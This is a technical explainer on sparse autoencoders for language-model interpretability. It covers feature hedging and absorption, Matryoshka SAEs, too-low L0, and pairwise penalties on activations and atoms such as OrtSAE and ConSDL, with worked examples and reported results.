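*HiPACE*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, scores "hedging" as 1 minus the absolute cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The latents they checked in Pythia-160m had an average cosine of 0.94, and they concluded that hedging did not explain the failure of their first absorption measure. But the hedging that Chanin and colleagues describe is a different property, which affects the encoder and decoder alike. If both vectors contain the same mixture, their cosine is 1 and the score is 0.

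Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption leaves more features without a latent. SAEs trained on language models probably have both problems, since even very wide ones appear to miss features.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

If a latent contains part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove this part. Chanin and colleagues used this prediction to define the hedging degree, which works as follows:

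1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 additional latents, then train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, subtract its atom in the unextended SAE from its atom in the extended one.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new atoms, and subtract the amount that lies in the space of 64 random atoms.
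5. Average the result over all the original latents.

They compare decoders because absorption by a new latent should change only the encoder of the old one.

Tests on Gemma 2 2B covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher for narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but did not reach zero at any width. Layer and L0 had much smaller effects, although very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs. L1 SAEs had a lower hedging degree than BatchTopK SAEs, possibly because an L1 penalty can prevent hedging between positively correlated features.

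When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent responded to CSS style sheets, the files that control a web page's appearance. Of the old latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files. A small part of the "rel" latent had apparently been representing CSS because the SAE lacked a CSS latent.

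The trend with width supports the explanation, but a hedging degree above zero is weaker evidence. Atoms tend to change along directions that are common in the data, and trained atoms also lie along such directions, so 64 random atoms are a lenient comparison. A composed latent that split when a new latent was added would also raise the hedging degree, whether the reconstruction error or the penalty had produced that composed latent. The hedging degree also rises with the number of added latents, up to about 250. Shi and colleagues list the paper as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

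### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a sequence of smaller SAEs inside a larger one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it to keep general features intact as the number of latents grows. Their main version for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents and five levels. For each batch, training does the following:

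1. The encoder computes the activations of all the latents, and BatchTopK selects the active ones.
2. The decoder reconstructs the inputs using only the first 2,048 latents, and the loss records the squared error.
3. It repeats this with the first 6,144 latents, then 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. Each level includes the latents of the previous levels.
4. The loss adds the five errors, plus the usual auxiliary term that revives dead latents.

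The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, so they have to give a useful reconstruction without the other latents. General features, which are present on many inputs, help most with this. The last group affects only the final error, so it can specialise.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the "short" latent is in the outer level. If the "starts with S" latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction misses only f₂, and its loss is 0.5. If the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, the inner level reconstructs nothing, and its loss is 1. If we count the L1 penalty once and ignore shrinkage, absorption at λ = 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.059 but raises the inner loss by 0.5.

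Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial features arranged in a tree, with as many latents as features. An ordinary SAE learned general latents that switched off when a specific feature was present. The Matryoshka SAE's general latents stayed on, and it recovered the feature directions with only small errors.

On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with several other types, including ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

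| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

Training with five levels took about 50% longer. The small loss in reconstruction is expected, because the inner levels limit absorption, which would otherwise let the SAE reconstruct inputs with fewer active latents. Matryoshka SAEs also did better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Most of their scores improved or held steady as the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, while those of other SAEs often declined.

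### Trading absorption for hedging

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs. In the example of "short", the inner level has one latent for two features, as in the single-latent case. With the frequencies used for absorption (p₁₀ = 0.20 and p₁₁ = 0.05), the inner error is lowest when the atom has 0.24 parts f₂ to one part f₁. The outer level has a separate latent for f₂, but this doesn't affect the inner error, so the nested loss that prevents absorption also encourages hedging.

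Chanin and colleagues suggest balancing the two by multiplying each level's loss by a weight β. They tested this with one general feature, which fired on 25% of inputs, and three specific features, each of which fired on 15% of the inputs where the general one fired. The inner level contained only the general latent. When the inner loss alone determined that latent, its encoder included positive amounts of the specific features. When β was 0, which makes the SAE an ordinary one, absorption gave the encoder negative amounts of them. At β = 0.25 the two effects roughly cancelled, and the dictionary was almost perfect.

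These SAEs started from the correct dictionary, so the experiment tests whether training keeps that dictionary but not whether it would find it. The balance also depends on how often each specific feature fires. When three specific features fired with probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 given the general feature, no single β worked for all three. At the best value found, 0.17, the general latent still contained some of the most common specific feature, and absorption still affected the rarest.

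On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels with between 128 and 32,768 latents, and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including how well single latents detect known concepts. Higher multiples did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts but not on a closely related one, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

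*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve SAEs' problems. Matryoshka SAEs hedge more in their inner levels, but this doesn't make them worse overall. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which combine correlation and hierarchy, SAEs with 4,096 latents had to represent 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions and firing patterns best, despite poor reconstruction. Their average F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. When features were more strongly correlated, the SAEs explained more variance but detected features slightly less well, as expected if they were hedging.

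### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) describes the resulting failure as a form of hedging.

Its smallest test uses five perpendicular features, each of which fires on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents recovered all five features at an L0 of 2. The test also used an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents. There, the latents for the other four features each included a positive component of f₀, even though the SAE had started from the correct dictionary. The component was negative when the correlations were −0.4, and there was no mixing when they were zero.

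In the 50-feature test described earlier, where the correct L0 was 11, every latent was mixed when L0 was 5. When L0 was 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures. The errors at low L0 were also harder to undo. Training that gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 found the correct features, but training that raised it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

The mixed dictionary meets the training objective better than the correct one. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct encoder and decoder had an error of 4.88 when limited to the same L0. The correct SAE could reconstruct only some of the features present, whereas each mixed latent also supplied part of several other features.

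### Why the correct dictionary is not a local minimum

*Sparse but Wrong* proves that training would move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there. The proof assumes perpendicular features, a tied encoder, no biases and a TopK limit of K active latents. The only other condition is that some inputs contain more than K features.

With K = 1, suppose both features are present at strengths m₁ and m₂, and the first is stronger, so only its latent fires. Change its atom from f₁ to f₁ + εf₂, rescaled to length 1. The squared error on this input becomes

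(m₂ − εm₁)² / (1 + ε²)

At ε = 0 this is m₂², and its slope is −2m₁m₂. On inputs where f₂ is absent or has its own active latent, the change adds an error proportional to ε². A small enough ε therefore always lowers the average error.

Unlike the tilt that an L1 penalty causes at full width, this tilt doesn't shrink with λ, because it reduces reconstruction error even without a penalty. If both features have strength 1, and f₁ fires alone on 30% of inputs and with f₂ on 10%, the best angle for the first atom is again 16.8° when the second atom stays at f₂. The second latent handles the inputs where f₂ is alone, but contributes nothing when both features are present.

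In the proof, the slope always favours adding a positive amount of the other feature, however the two are correlated, because strengths are positive. But the five-feature SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. The discrepancy is probably due to the decoder bias, which the proof leaves out. As in the single-latent experiments, a bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so an atom needs to supply only the difference from that average.

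If the number of features varies between inputs, TopK with K set to the true average still activates too few latents for inputs with more than K features. BatchTopK can give those inputs extra latents, which may be why it recovered the features when K was set to the true average.

An L1 SAE has no fixed limit on the number of active latents, but a strong penalty can have a similar effect. When the atoms are perpendicular and correct, the penalty switches off the latents of any features with strength λ or less. Tilting another active atom towards one of these missing features lowers the reconstruction error, so minimizing that error mixes the features. The coefficient of a JumpReLU penalty did not need precise tuning, at least on the 50-feature data, where L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of values.

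### Comparing SAEs by their reconstruction error

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the method with the lower error at each L0. On the 50-feature data, this comparison ranks the trained dictionary above the correct one at every L0 below 11. Such a plot could therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that finds exactly the right features.

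Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a related problem with matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time based on what remains unexplained. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five types tested but recovered the true features poorly. As the features overlapped more in direction, the SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

The case for several of the improvements over L1 described earlier, including JumpReLU, rests partly on better reconstruction at the same L0. These methods do reduce shrinkage, and lower error is useful when the aim is reconstruction. But we can't tell from lower error whether the latents are closer to the model's features, particularly when L0 may be too low.

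### Does a real model have a true L0?

Nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activations, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms. Suppose two perpendicular features each have a latent, and each latent's atom also has a cosine of 0.3 with a third feature perpendicular to both. The cosine between the two atoms is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Mixing at too low or too high an L0 should raise the average in this way, and on the 50-feature data the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

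The paper tested BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on language models at many values of L0. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents also did best near this L0 on a benchmark of over 100 tasks. The paper estimates that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is roughly 200 to 250, but most publicly available SAEs with a listed L0 use fewer than 100 active latents.

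The agreement between the two tests is encouraging because the cosine measure does not use the classifiers' labels. It is stronger evidence that an L0 well below 100 is too low for these SAEs than it is for any exact value. The Gemma layer 5 curve is almost flat over a wide range above 200 that includes its lowest point, so the paper uses the bend in the curve instead. The cosine measure also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If related features overlap, as they did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, the dictionary with the smallest cosines may not be the correct one.

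The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the paper's test with only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the cosine measure was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. The latents still contained parts of the other 25 features, so the right L0 reduced the mixing but could not make up for having too few latents. In a language model, a wider SAE should also have a higher best L0, and there is no known width at which every feature has a latent.

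Even at a fixed width, one average L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The paper suggests that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, performed better at high L0 than BatchTopK, which is consistent with that explanation. For a trained language model, then, a "true L0" is best read as the range in which a particular SAE mixes features least, not as a count of the features the model uses.

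## Penalties that take account of pairs

The penalties compared so far treat all pairs of active latents alike. A pairwise term makes the penalty depend on the pair. It can act on the activations, penalizing some combinations more than others, or on the atoms, penalizing similar directions more than perpendicular ones. Either kind can keep features separate that an L1 penalty would merge, but a term with the wrong sign makes the merging worse.

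### The sign of the pair term

Take two latents and add the product of their activations to the L1 penalty:

λ(z₁ + z₂) + s z₁z₂

The product is zero unless both latents are active, so s changes the penalty only when they are used together. If two perpendicular features of strength 1 are both present, the penalty is 2λ + s with separate latents and √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, with a composed latent.

A positive s penalises overlap between latents, which gives the composed latent a larger advantage. At s = 0.5λ, the composed latent reduces the total penalty by 1.09λ instead of 0.59λ. *Selfless Sequential Learning* (2018) penalised the products of neurons' activations, a penalty that is zero only if at most one neuron is active per example. The paper describes this as too harsh and weights the penalty so that active neurons mainly inhibit their neighbours. An SAE could also bring such a penalty to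 zero by learning one latent for every combination of features.

Separate latents incur a smaller penalty than the composed one only if s is below −0.586λ. Combinations that occur often therefore need a negative s. A positive s makes sense only for features that seldom or never occur together, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday".

A discount of 0.586λ gives separate latents a lower penalty than a complete merger, but not a lower penalty than a partial one. In the example of the word "short", the atom for "short" can absorb a share δ of the "starts with S" direction. Ignoring shrinkage, the activations are then 1 − δ for the general latent and √(1 + δ²) for the specific one. At s = −0.6λ, the penalty is lowest at δ ≈ 0.5, so the general latent would still lose about half its activation. The separate dictionary has the lowest penalty only once s reaches −λ. The general latent then adds nothing to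 the penalty when the specific one has an activation of 1, just as the general feature needed no extra bits in the earlier coding example. The same threshold removes the tilt between two features that often fire together, and a larger discount makes the atoms tilt away from each other.

The right value of s also depends on the strength of the features. When both activations double, the L1 penalty doubles but their product quadruples. The threshold is −0.5λ at strength 2 and −2λ at strength ½, so no single s suits features whose strength varies.

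### What a pair term does to the code

For many latents, we can collect the pair prices in a symmetric matrix S with zeros on its diagonal, and add ½zᵀSz to the loss. Each pair then contributes Sᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ. The expansion of the squared error already contained ½zᵀDᵀDz, so the loss becomes

loss = ½‖x‖² − Σᵢ (aᵢ − λ)zᵢ + ½ zᵀ(DᵀD + S)z

and each active latent satisfies

zᵢ = aᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ + Sᵢⱼ) zⱼ − λ

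When we solve for the code, a pair penalty therefore has the same effect as changing the cosine between two atoms, but it leaves the readings aᵢ unchanged. Even if two atoms are perpendicular, a positive penalty makes their latents inhibit each other, and a negative one makes them excite each other.

Excitation can cause false activations. With perpendicular atoms, λ = 0.1 and s = −0.1, an activation of 0.9 in one latent lowers the other's threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. This is reasonable if the active latent represents "golden retriever" and the other represents "dog", but not the other way round, since most dogs are not golden retrievers. The product z₁z₂ is symmetric, so it cannot represent a one-way implication by itself. Doubling the "golden retriever" latent's L1 weight to 0.2 corrects this. Its threshold is then 0.11 when the "dog" latent is at 0.9, while the "dog" latent's threshold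 still falls to 0.01 when the "golden retriever" latent is at 0.9.

The loss is convex in the code as long as DᵀD + S has no negative eigenvalue. For two atoms with cosine c, this means c + s must lie between −1 and 1, which allows a discount of λ between perpendicular atoms. The condition is much harder to satisfy when atoms outnumber dimensions. The three arrows at 120° to each other sum to zero, so the code (t, t, t) contributes nothing to the reconstruction. If one pair has a discount of λ, this code adds 3λt − λt² to the loss, which is negative for t above 3 and falls without limit. A squared penalty like the elastic net's can restore the minimum, but it also spreads activation across more latents.

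A pair term also makes the code harder for the encoder to compute. For perpendicular atoms, a single pass gives the exact L1 code. With a pair term, each atom's activation depends on the other's, so a single pass can usually only approximate the solution.

### Learning which combinations to expect

Sparse coding researchers tried pairwise terms on images long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Garrigues and Olshausen (2007), in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images*, replaced the independent prior with one that links the atoms. Each atom has a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the atom is active and −1 if it is silent. The probability of a pattern of switches is proportional to

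exp(½ sᵀWs + bᵀs)

where a positive Wᵢⱼ makes atoms i and j more likely to be active together, and a negative bᵢ keeps atom i mostly silent. Physicists call this an Ising model. The strength of an active atom comes from a separate Gaussian distribution, so the discount for a pair doesn't depend on how strong the two activations are.

Such a prior can penalize a pair of features less than either feature alone. In the first section's example, two features fired together on 9% of inputs, each fired alone on 1%, and neither fired on the other 89%. If the penalty for a pattern is the negative logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability that neither feature fires, the penalty is ln(0.89/0.01) = 4.49 for one feature alone and ln(0.89/0.09) = 2.29 for both together. A composed latent that fired independently on 9% of inputs would have a penalty of ln(0.91/0.09) = 2.31, so it would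 no longer have an advantage over the pair.

Garrigues and Olshausen first tested whether their method could recover a known model. They drew 100,000 inputs from a model with eight atoms in seven dimensions (the seven axes and their diagonal) and random weights between the switches. The method recovered the atoms exactly and the weights with high accuracy. They then learned 256 atoms from patches of photographs. Most of the weights were small, with a long tail of positive values. The atoms in each of the ten pairs with the largest positive weights had similar orientations, while those in most of the ten pairs with the most negative weights had different ones. The weights learned from photographs therefore mainly lowered the penalty for using two atoms together, as the sign argument suggests.

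The codes used about half as many active atoms as codes from an L1 prior at a similar reconstruction quality. The pair weights may not explain all of this reduction, because unlike L1, the new prior also allows exact zeros and does not shrink active coefficients in the same way. The method did no better than L1 at removing noise from images or filling in missing parts.

The atoms hardly changed. Garrigues and Olshausen first learned them with ordinary sparse coding, then fitted the pair weights, and only afterwards refined the atoms with the full model. This order matters for separating features because, if ordinary sparse coding has already merged two features, the pair weights describe how the merged atoms behave. In 2012, Peleg, Eldar and Elad used the same kind of prior, which they called a Boltzmann machine, to recover sparse codes.

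Gregor, Szlam and LeCun (2011), in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, dropped the L1 penalty and charged only for pairs. Their loss for non-negative codes is

‖x − Dz‖² + zᵀSz

which is twice the form above with λ = 0. A latent on its own is free. When others are active, it pays an L1 penalty with weight proportional to Σⱼ Sᵢⱼzⱼ, so its price depends on which latents they are. If the input doubles, the best code doubles as well, whereas an L1 penalty sets the code for a weak enough input to zero.

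They first chose S by hand. In one experiment, they placed the latents on a tree and set the penalty for a pair to zero if one latent was a descendant of the other. For all other pairs, the penalty was proportional to their distance in the tree. "Dog" and "golden retriever" would be able to fire together without a penalty, but "golden retriever" and "poodle" would not. When trained on image patches, the model placed coarse patterns near the root and finer versions of them further down each branch.

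The loss is not convex, so the codes were also checked against an exhaustive search over the branches. At the strongest penalty tested, the codes used almost no forbidden pairs, but their average loss was 21.67, about 5% higher than the 20.58 of the best tree-structured codes.

They then learned S from the data. Training lowers the penalty on pairs that are often active together, while each latent's penalties must add up to a fixed total. Without that constraint, S would go to zero. They tested this on 13,233 photographs of faces, using patterns of 16 by 16 pixels in images of 48 by 48. When they used the learned S to choose combinations of patterns, the results had facial parts in plausible positions, although each pattern covered only a small part of a face.

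In this experiment the penalty weight on a pair cannot fall below zero, so a common pair may add nothing to the total penalty, but it can't lower it. When a pair's weight is zero, the two separate latents incur the same penalty as a composed one if nothing else is active. If a third latent is active and has the same positive weight with each of them, the penalty is again 29% lower for the composed latent. Gregor and colleagues mention negative weights as an option, provided that something limits how much excitation a latent can receive.

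Group penalties are an older alternative that keeps the problem convex. They penalize the length of a group of activations, √(z₁² + z₂²), instead of their sum. When two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1, the penalty is √2 λ whether separate latents or one composed latent represents them. But the penalty is also the same for any rotation of the two atoms, so it does not favor the true directions.

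Nested groups work better when one feature implies another. Suppose the penalty is λ times the specific latent's activation, plus λ times the Euclidean length of the two latents' activations together. On "short", the penalty is 2.41λ with separate latents and 2.83λ with full absorption. It is lowest, at 2.30λ, with partial absorption, where the general latent still has an activation of about 0.69 and so would keep detecting the feature, although too weakly. However, someone has to specify the groups in advance, and nobody has a list of which features imply which in a language model.

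Learning the pair terms avoids the need for a list, but it can reinforce mistakes already in the dictionary, because the terms are fitted to which latents fire together rather than which features do. After full absorption, the "starts with S" and "short" latents never fire together, so a fitted prior would treat them as mutually exclusive and discourage the correct code. The opposite error is also possible. If an SAE has split one feature of strength √2 between two latents, each with activation 1, the two always fire together, so the fitted term would lower their penalty. At s = −λ their total penalty is λ, less than the 1.41λ for a single correct latent.

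### Keeping atoms apart

Penalties on the atoms don't require information about which features fire together. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till proposed adding the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs of atoms to the loss. A composed atom halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so it increases this penalty. So does the absorbed atom for "short", which has the same cosine with the "starts with S" atom.

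Let γ be the weight of the penalty on the cosine. Near the separate dictionary, absorbing a small share δ lowers the average L1 penalty by about λp₁₁δ and raises the cosine by about δ. The separate dictionary is therefore stable if γ is at least λp₁₁, which is 0.005 for λ = 0.1 and p₁₁ = 0.05. If the cosine is squared, the penalty grows only as γδ², so some tilt always remains. With γ = 0.05, the atom would tilt by about 3°, which is harmless in practice, but a squared penalty has to be stronger to have a similar effect.

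When there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms can't all be perpendicular, so how the penalty adds up the pairs also matters. For example, four atoms in a plane could lie along two perpendicular directions, two atoms to each, or along four different directions at 45° intervals.

| Penalty | Two directions, each used twice | Four directions, 45° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute cosines | 2 | 2.83 |
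| Sum of squared cosines | 2 | 2 |
| Average of each atom's largest cosine, squared | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum of absolute cosines is lower for exact duplicates than for four distinct directions, and the sum of squares is the same for both. Till suggested penalising close alignment heavily and slight alignment lightly, which would avoid this problem. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot products of all pairs in a TopK SAE, so the rest of the loss has to prevent duplicates.

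A commenter on Till's post tried a penalty combining the average and largest cosines on a one-layer language model, with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, with similar numbers of active latents (about 17 and 18). The small loss was encouraging, but the commenter did not measure whether the latents were less composed.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, carried out a fuller test. Their method adds the following steps to a BatchTopK SAE:

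1. Divide the latents at random into chunks, with a new division at each training step.
2. For each atom, find its largest cosine with any other atom in its chunk.
3. Square these cosines and average them over all the atoms.
4. Add the average to the loss, with weight γ = 0.25.

This is the penalty in the last row of the table above, applied within chunks. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with an average of 70 active. The results below are all for layer 20. "Nearest cosine" is each atom's largest cosine with another atom, averaged over all atoms. The composition score comes from training a meta-SAE on the atoms, and a lower score means the atoms share fewer parts. The ReLU SAEs have an L1 penalty.

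| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Nearest cosine | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
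| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

Compared with BatchTopK, the penalty more than halved absorption on both models and reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but worse reconstruction. OrtSAE was slightly better than BatchTopK at removing unwanted correlations from a classifier, and its latents were about as easy to interpret.

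The absorption results are more convincing evidence than the lower composition scores. Less similar atoms necessarily have fewer parts in common, so the penalty could lower the composition scores without bringing the atoms any closer to the model's features. In OrtSAE, 9% of atoms had no close counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues treat these atoms as new features, but some could be directions that the penalty pushed away from real features.

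In one of their examples, OrtSAE does seem to undo absorption. A BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen", and its atom was close to a sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general.

### Penalties that absorption can satisfy

A penalty on similar directions has this effect only if it applies to the atoms. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead uses a "bi-orthogonality" penalty, which pushes each latent's encoder vector to be perpendicular to the atoms of other latents. It applies the penalty to the general latents at the top of a two-level SAE, to discourage several latents from representing the same concept, and reports that this greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

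For absorption between two such latents, however, the penalty would have no effect. In the example of "short", the encoder vectors are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂, and the atoms are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁. The dot product of the general encoder vector and the specific atom is δ − δ = 0, and the dot product of the specific encoder vector and the general atom is also zero. Every stage from the separate dictionary to the absorbed one therefore fully satisfies the penalty. An advantage of the penalty is that it doesn't force apart features that really overlap, because the encoder can compensate for their overlap.

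*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) takes up Till's argument differently, with an encoder, top-AFA, that chooses the number of active latents so that the length of the code matches the length of the input. For perpendicular atoms, an exact code has this property, but so does a composed latent. For two features of strength 1, the separate code (1, 1) and the composed latent's single activation of √2 both have length √2, so matching the lengths cannot distinguish them.

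The matching pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses no orthogonality penalty. It chooses each latent to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, so successive choices tend to be nearly perpendicular. The dictionary as a whole can still contain similar atoms, which suits a hierarchy whose related features overlap. However, the procedure favours absorption when the number of steps is limited, because encoding "short" takes one step with the absorbed dictionary and two with separate latents.

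### Penalising only atoms that are active together

The extra term in ConSDL, the method of Choi and colleagues, compares only atoms that are active on the same input. For each active atom, it finds the most similar other active atom and calls their cosine c. If c exceeds a margin μ, the pair contributes

(c − μ)²

and the term averages these contributions. Pairs below the margin pay nothing. Training holds the codes and the choice of pairs fixed while it applies this term, so the term can rotate atoms but cannot directly switch latents off.

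On Pythia-160M, the term eliminated the near-duplicate atoms. On the image model CLIP, it reduced them from 5,564 to 1 in a dictionary of 12,288. The average cosine between matched atoms from different runs fell from 0.85 to 0.78, but duplicates partly account for the higher figure. When Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates before comparing runs, the score without the term fell, while the score with it stayed high. The term didn't harm reconstruction on Pythia, where explained variance was 0.92 without it and 0.93 with it.

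A penalty applied only to atoms that are active on the same input does not push apart similar features that never occur together. The nearly parallel pair in the first section has a cosine of 0.96. A penalty on all pairs would push its atoms apart, but the co-active penalty does not, because the two features never fire on the same input.

The co-active penalty misses complete absorption for the same reason. Once the "short" latent has fully absorbed "starts with S", the general latent is off whenever the specific one fires, so their cosine of 0.71 adds no penalty. The penalty might still slow absorption, because both latents are active while absorption is partial. If μ is below 0.71, the pair starts to incur the penalty before absorption is complete. But the penalty can't reverse absorption once it is complete, or turn the latents for the parts back on once a composed latent has switched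 them off, so fewer duplicates are not evidence of less absorption.

### When the true features overlap

Penalties on atoms are based on the assumption that a large cosine between two atoms is a sign of a mistake. This assumption fails if the network itself uses overlapping directions, as the networks of Prieto and colleagues did for "December" and "Christmas".

Suppose the true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so f₂ = 0.5f₁ + 0.87u, where u is perpendicular to f₁. A strong enough orthogonality penalty would keep the first atom at f₁ and move the second to u. Reconstructing an input that contains only f₂ would then take both latents, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87. If f₁ is "December" and f₂ is "Christmas", the "December" latent would fire at half strength on a mention of Christmas that has nothing to do with the month.

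An orthogonality penalty does less harm if the second feature implies the first. Inputs then contain either f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂ = 1.5f₁ + 0.87u. With the perpendicular atoms f₁ and u, the codes are (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.87), so the correct latents fire on every input, and only the strengths and the second direction are wrong. Orthogonality penalties are therefore safer for hierarchical features than for other overlapping features.

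Till suggested using reconstruction as a test, since reconstruction should get substantially worse if the assumption about the directions is bad. The small losses for OrtSAE support near-perpendicular features under this test. But in the example above, perpendicular atoms reconstruct every input exactly, and the only sign of a problem is an extra active latent. With a limit of 70 active latents, a moderate number of such errors might have little effect on explained variance. The test can therefore detect a penalty that is far too strong, but it can't confirm that the features are perpendicular.

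Till expected to have to tune the penalty's weight for this reason. If the weight is too low, composed atoms remain, and if it is too high, the SAE misses features that are truly aligned. Absorption measurements can help set the weight for known hierarchies such as first letters, but they wouldn't detect a false "December" activation.

### The number of pairs

An SAE with 131,072 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs. Storing a penalty weight for each pair as a four-byte number would take 34 gigabytes. Comparing every pair of atoms at each training step would take about 32 times as much arithmetic as encoding a batch of 2,048 tokens.

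Comparing only active latents greatly reduces the number of pairs, since 64 active latents form only 2,016. In ConSDL's widest dictionaries, the co-active term took 19% of the training time on Pythia-160M and 6% on CLIP. Solving for the codes took most of the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues reduce the computation by comparing latents only within chunks. With 65,536 latents in eight chunks of 8,192, each step compares 268 million pairs instead of 2.1 billion. The chunk size stays the same as the SAE grows, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of latents. They also found they could apply the penalty at every fifth step with five times the weight. With eight chunks, training then took 11% longer than it did for BatchTopK, and with 64 chunks it took 4% longer. Using more chunks means that similar atoms are compared less often, and the average cosine similarity between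 an atom and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64.

Computing the sum of squared cosines does not require chunks, because the squared entries of DᵀD have the same sum as those of DDᵀ, which has one row and column per dimension instead of one per latent. For 4,096 dimensions, DDᵀ has about 17 million entries. However, this penalty does not distinguish duplicates from evenly spread atoms.

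If the penalties on activations are learned, data could be a tighter limit than computation. With 64 of 131,072 latents active on average, two typical independent latents fire together about 240 times in a billion tokens, which is enough for a rough estimate. For two independent latents that each fire on one token in 100,000, the expected number is 0.1, which is too few for an SAE to learn whether the pair should get a lower or higher penalty.

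### What pair terms cannot express

A pair term cannot separate two features that always fire together in the same proportion, because no training objective can, as the first section explained. A discount would make the SAE more likely to use two latents, but it would not help identify which two directions are correct.

Discounts can also add up to too much. "Golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal", so these features form three pairs. If every pair has a discount of λ, the total penalty with all three active at strength 1 is 3λ − 3λ = 0, although the rarest feature should still add to the penalty. With four levels, the total would be 4λ − 6λ = −2λ, and activating all four latents would lower the loss. In such a chain, only neighbouring levels should get a discount, which keeps the total penalty at λ for any number of levels. Fitting all the pair weights together, as Garrigues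 and Olshausen did, can take account of these indirect links, but setting each weight from that pair's own co-firing rate cannot.

Other dependences involve three features and don't show up in any pair. Suppose each of three features fires on 10% of inputs, and any two fire together on 1%, exactly as often as if they were independent. The third could still fire whenever the other two do. All three would then fire together on 1% of inputs instead of the 0.1% expected by chance. A composed latent for the three perpendicular features would reduce the L1 penalty on those inputs from 3λ to 1.73λ. But every pair looks independent, so a pair term based on correlations would not lower the penalty on the separate latents to offset this reduction. Adding a term for each triple would require about 375 trillion weights for 131,072 latents, although an input with 64 active latents would use only 41,664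 of them.

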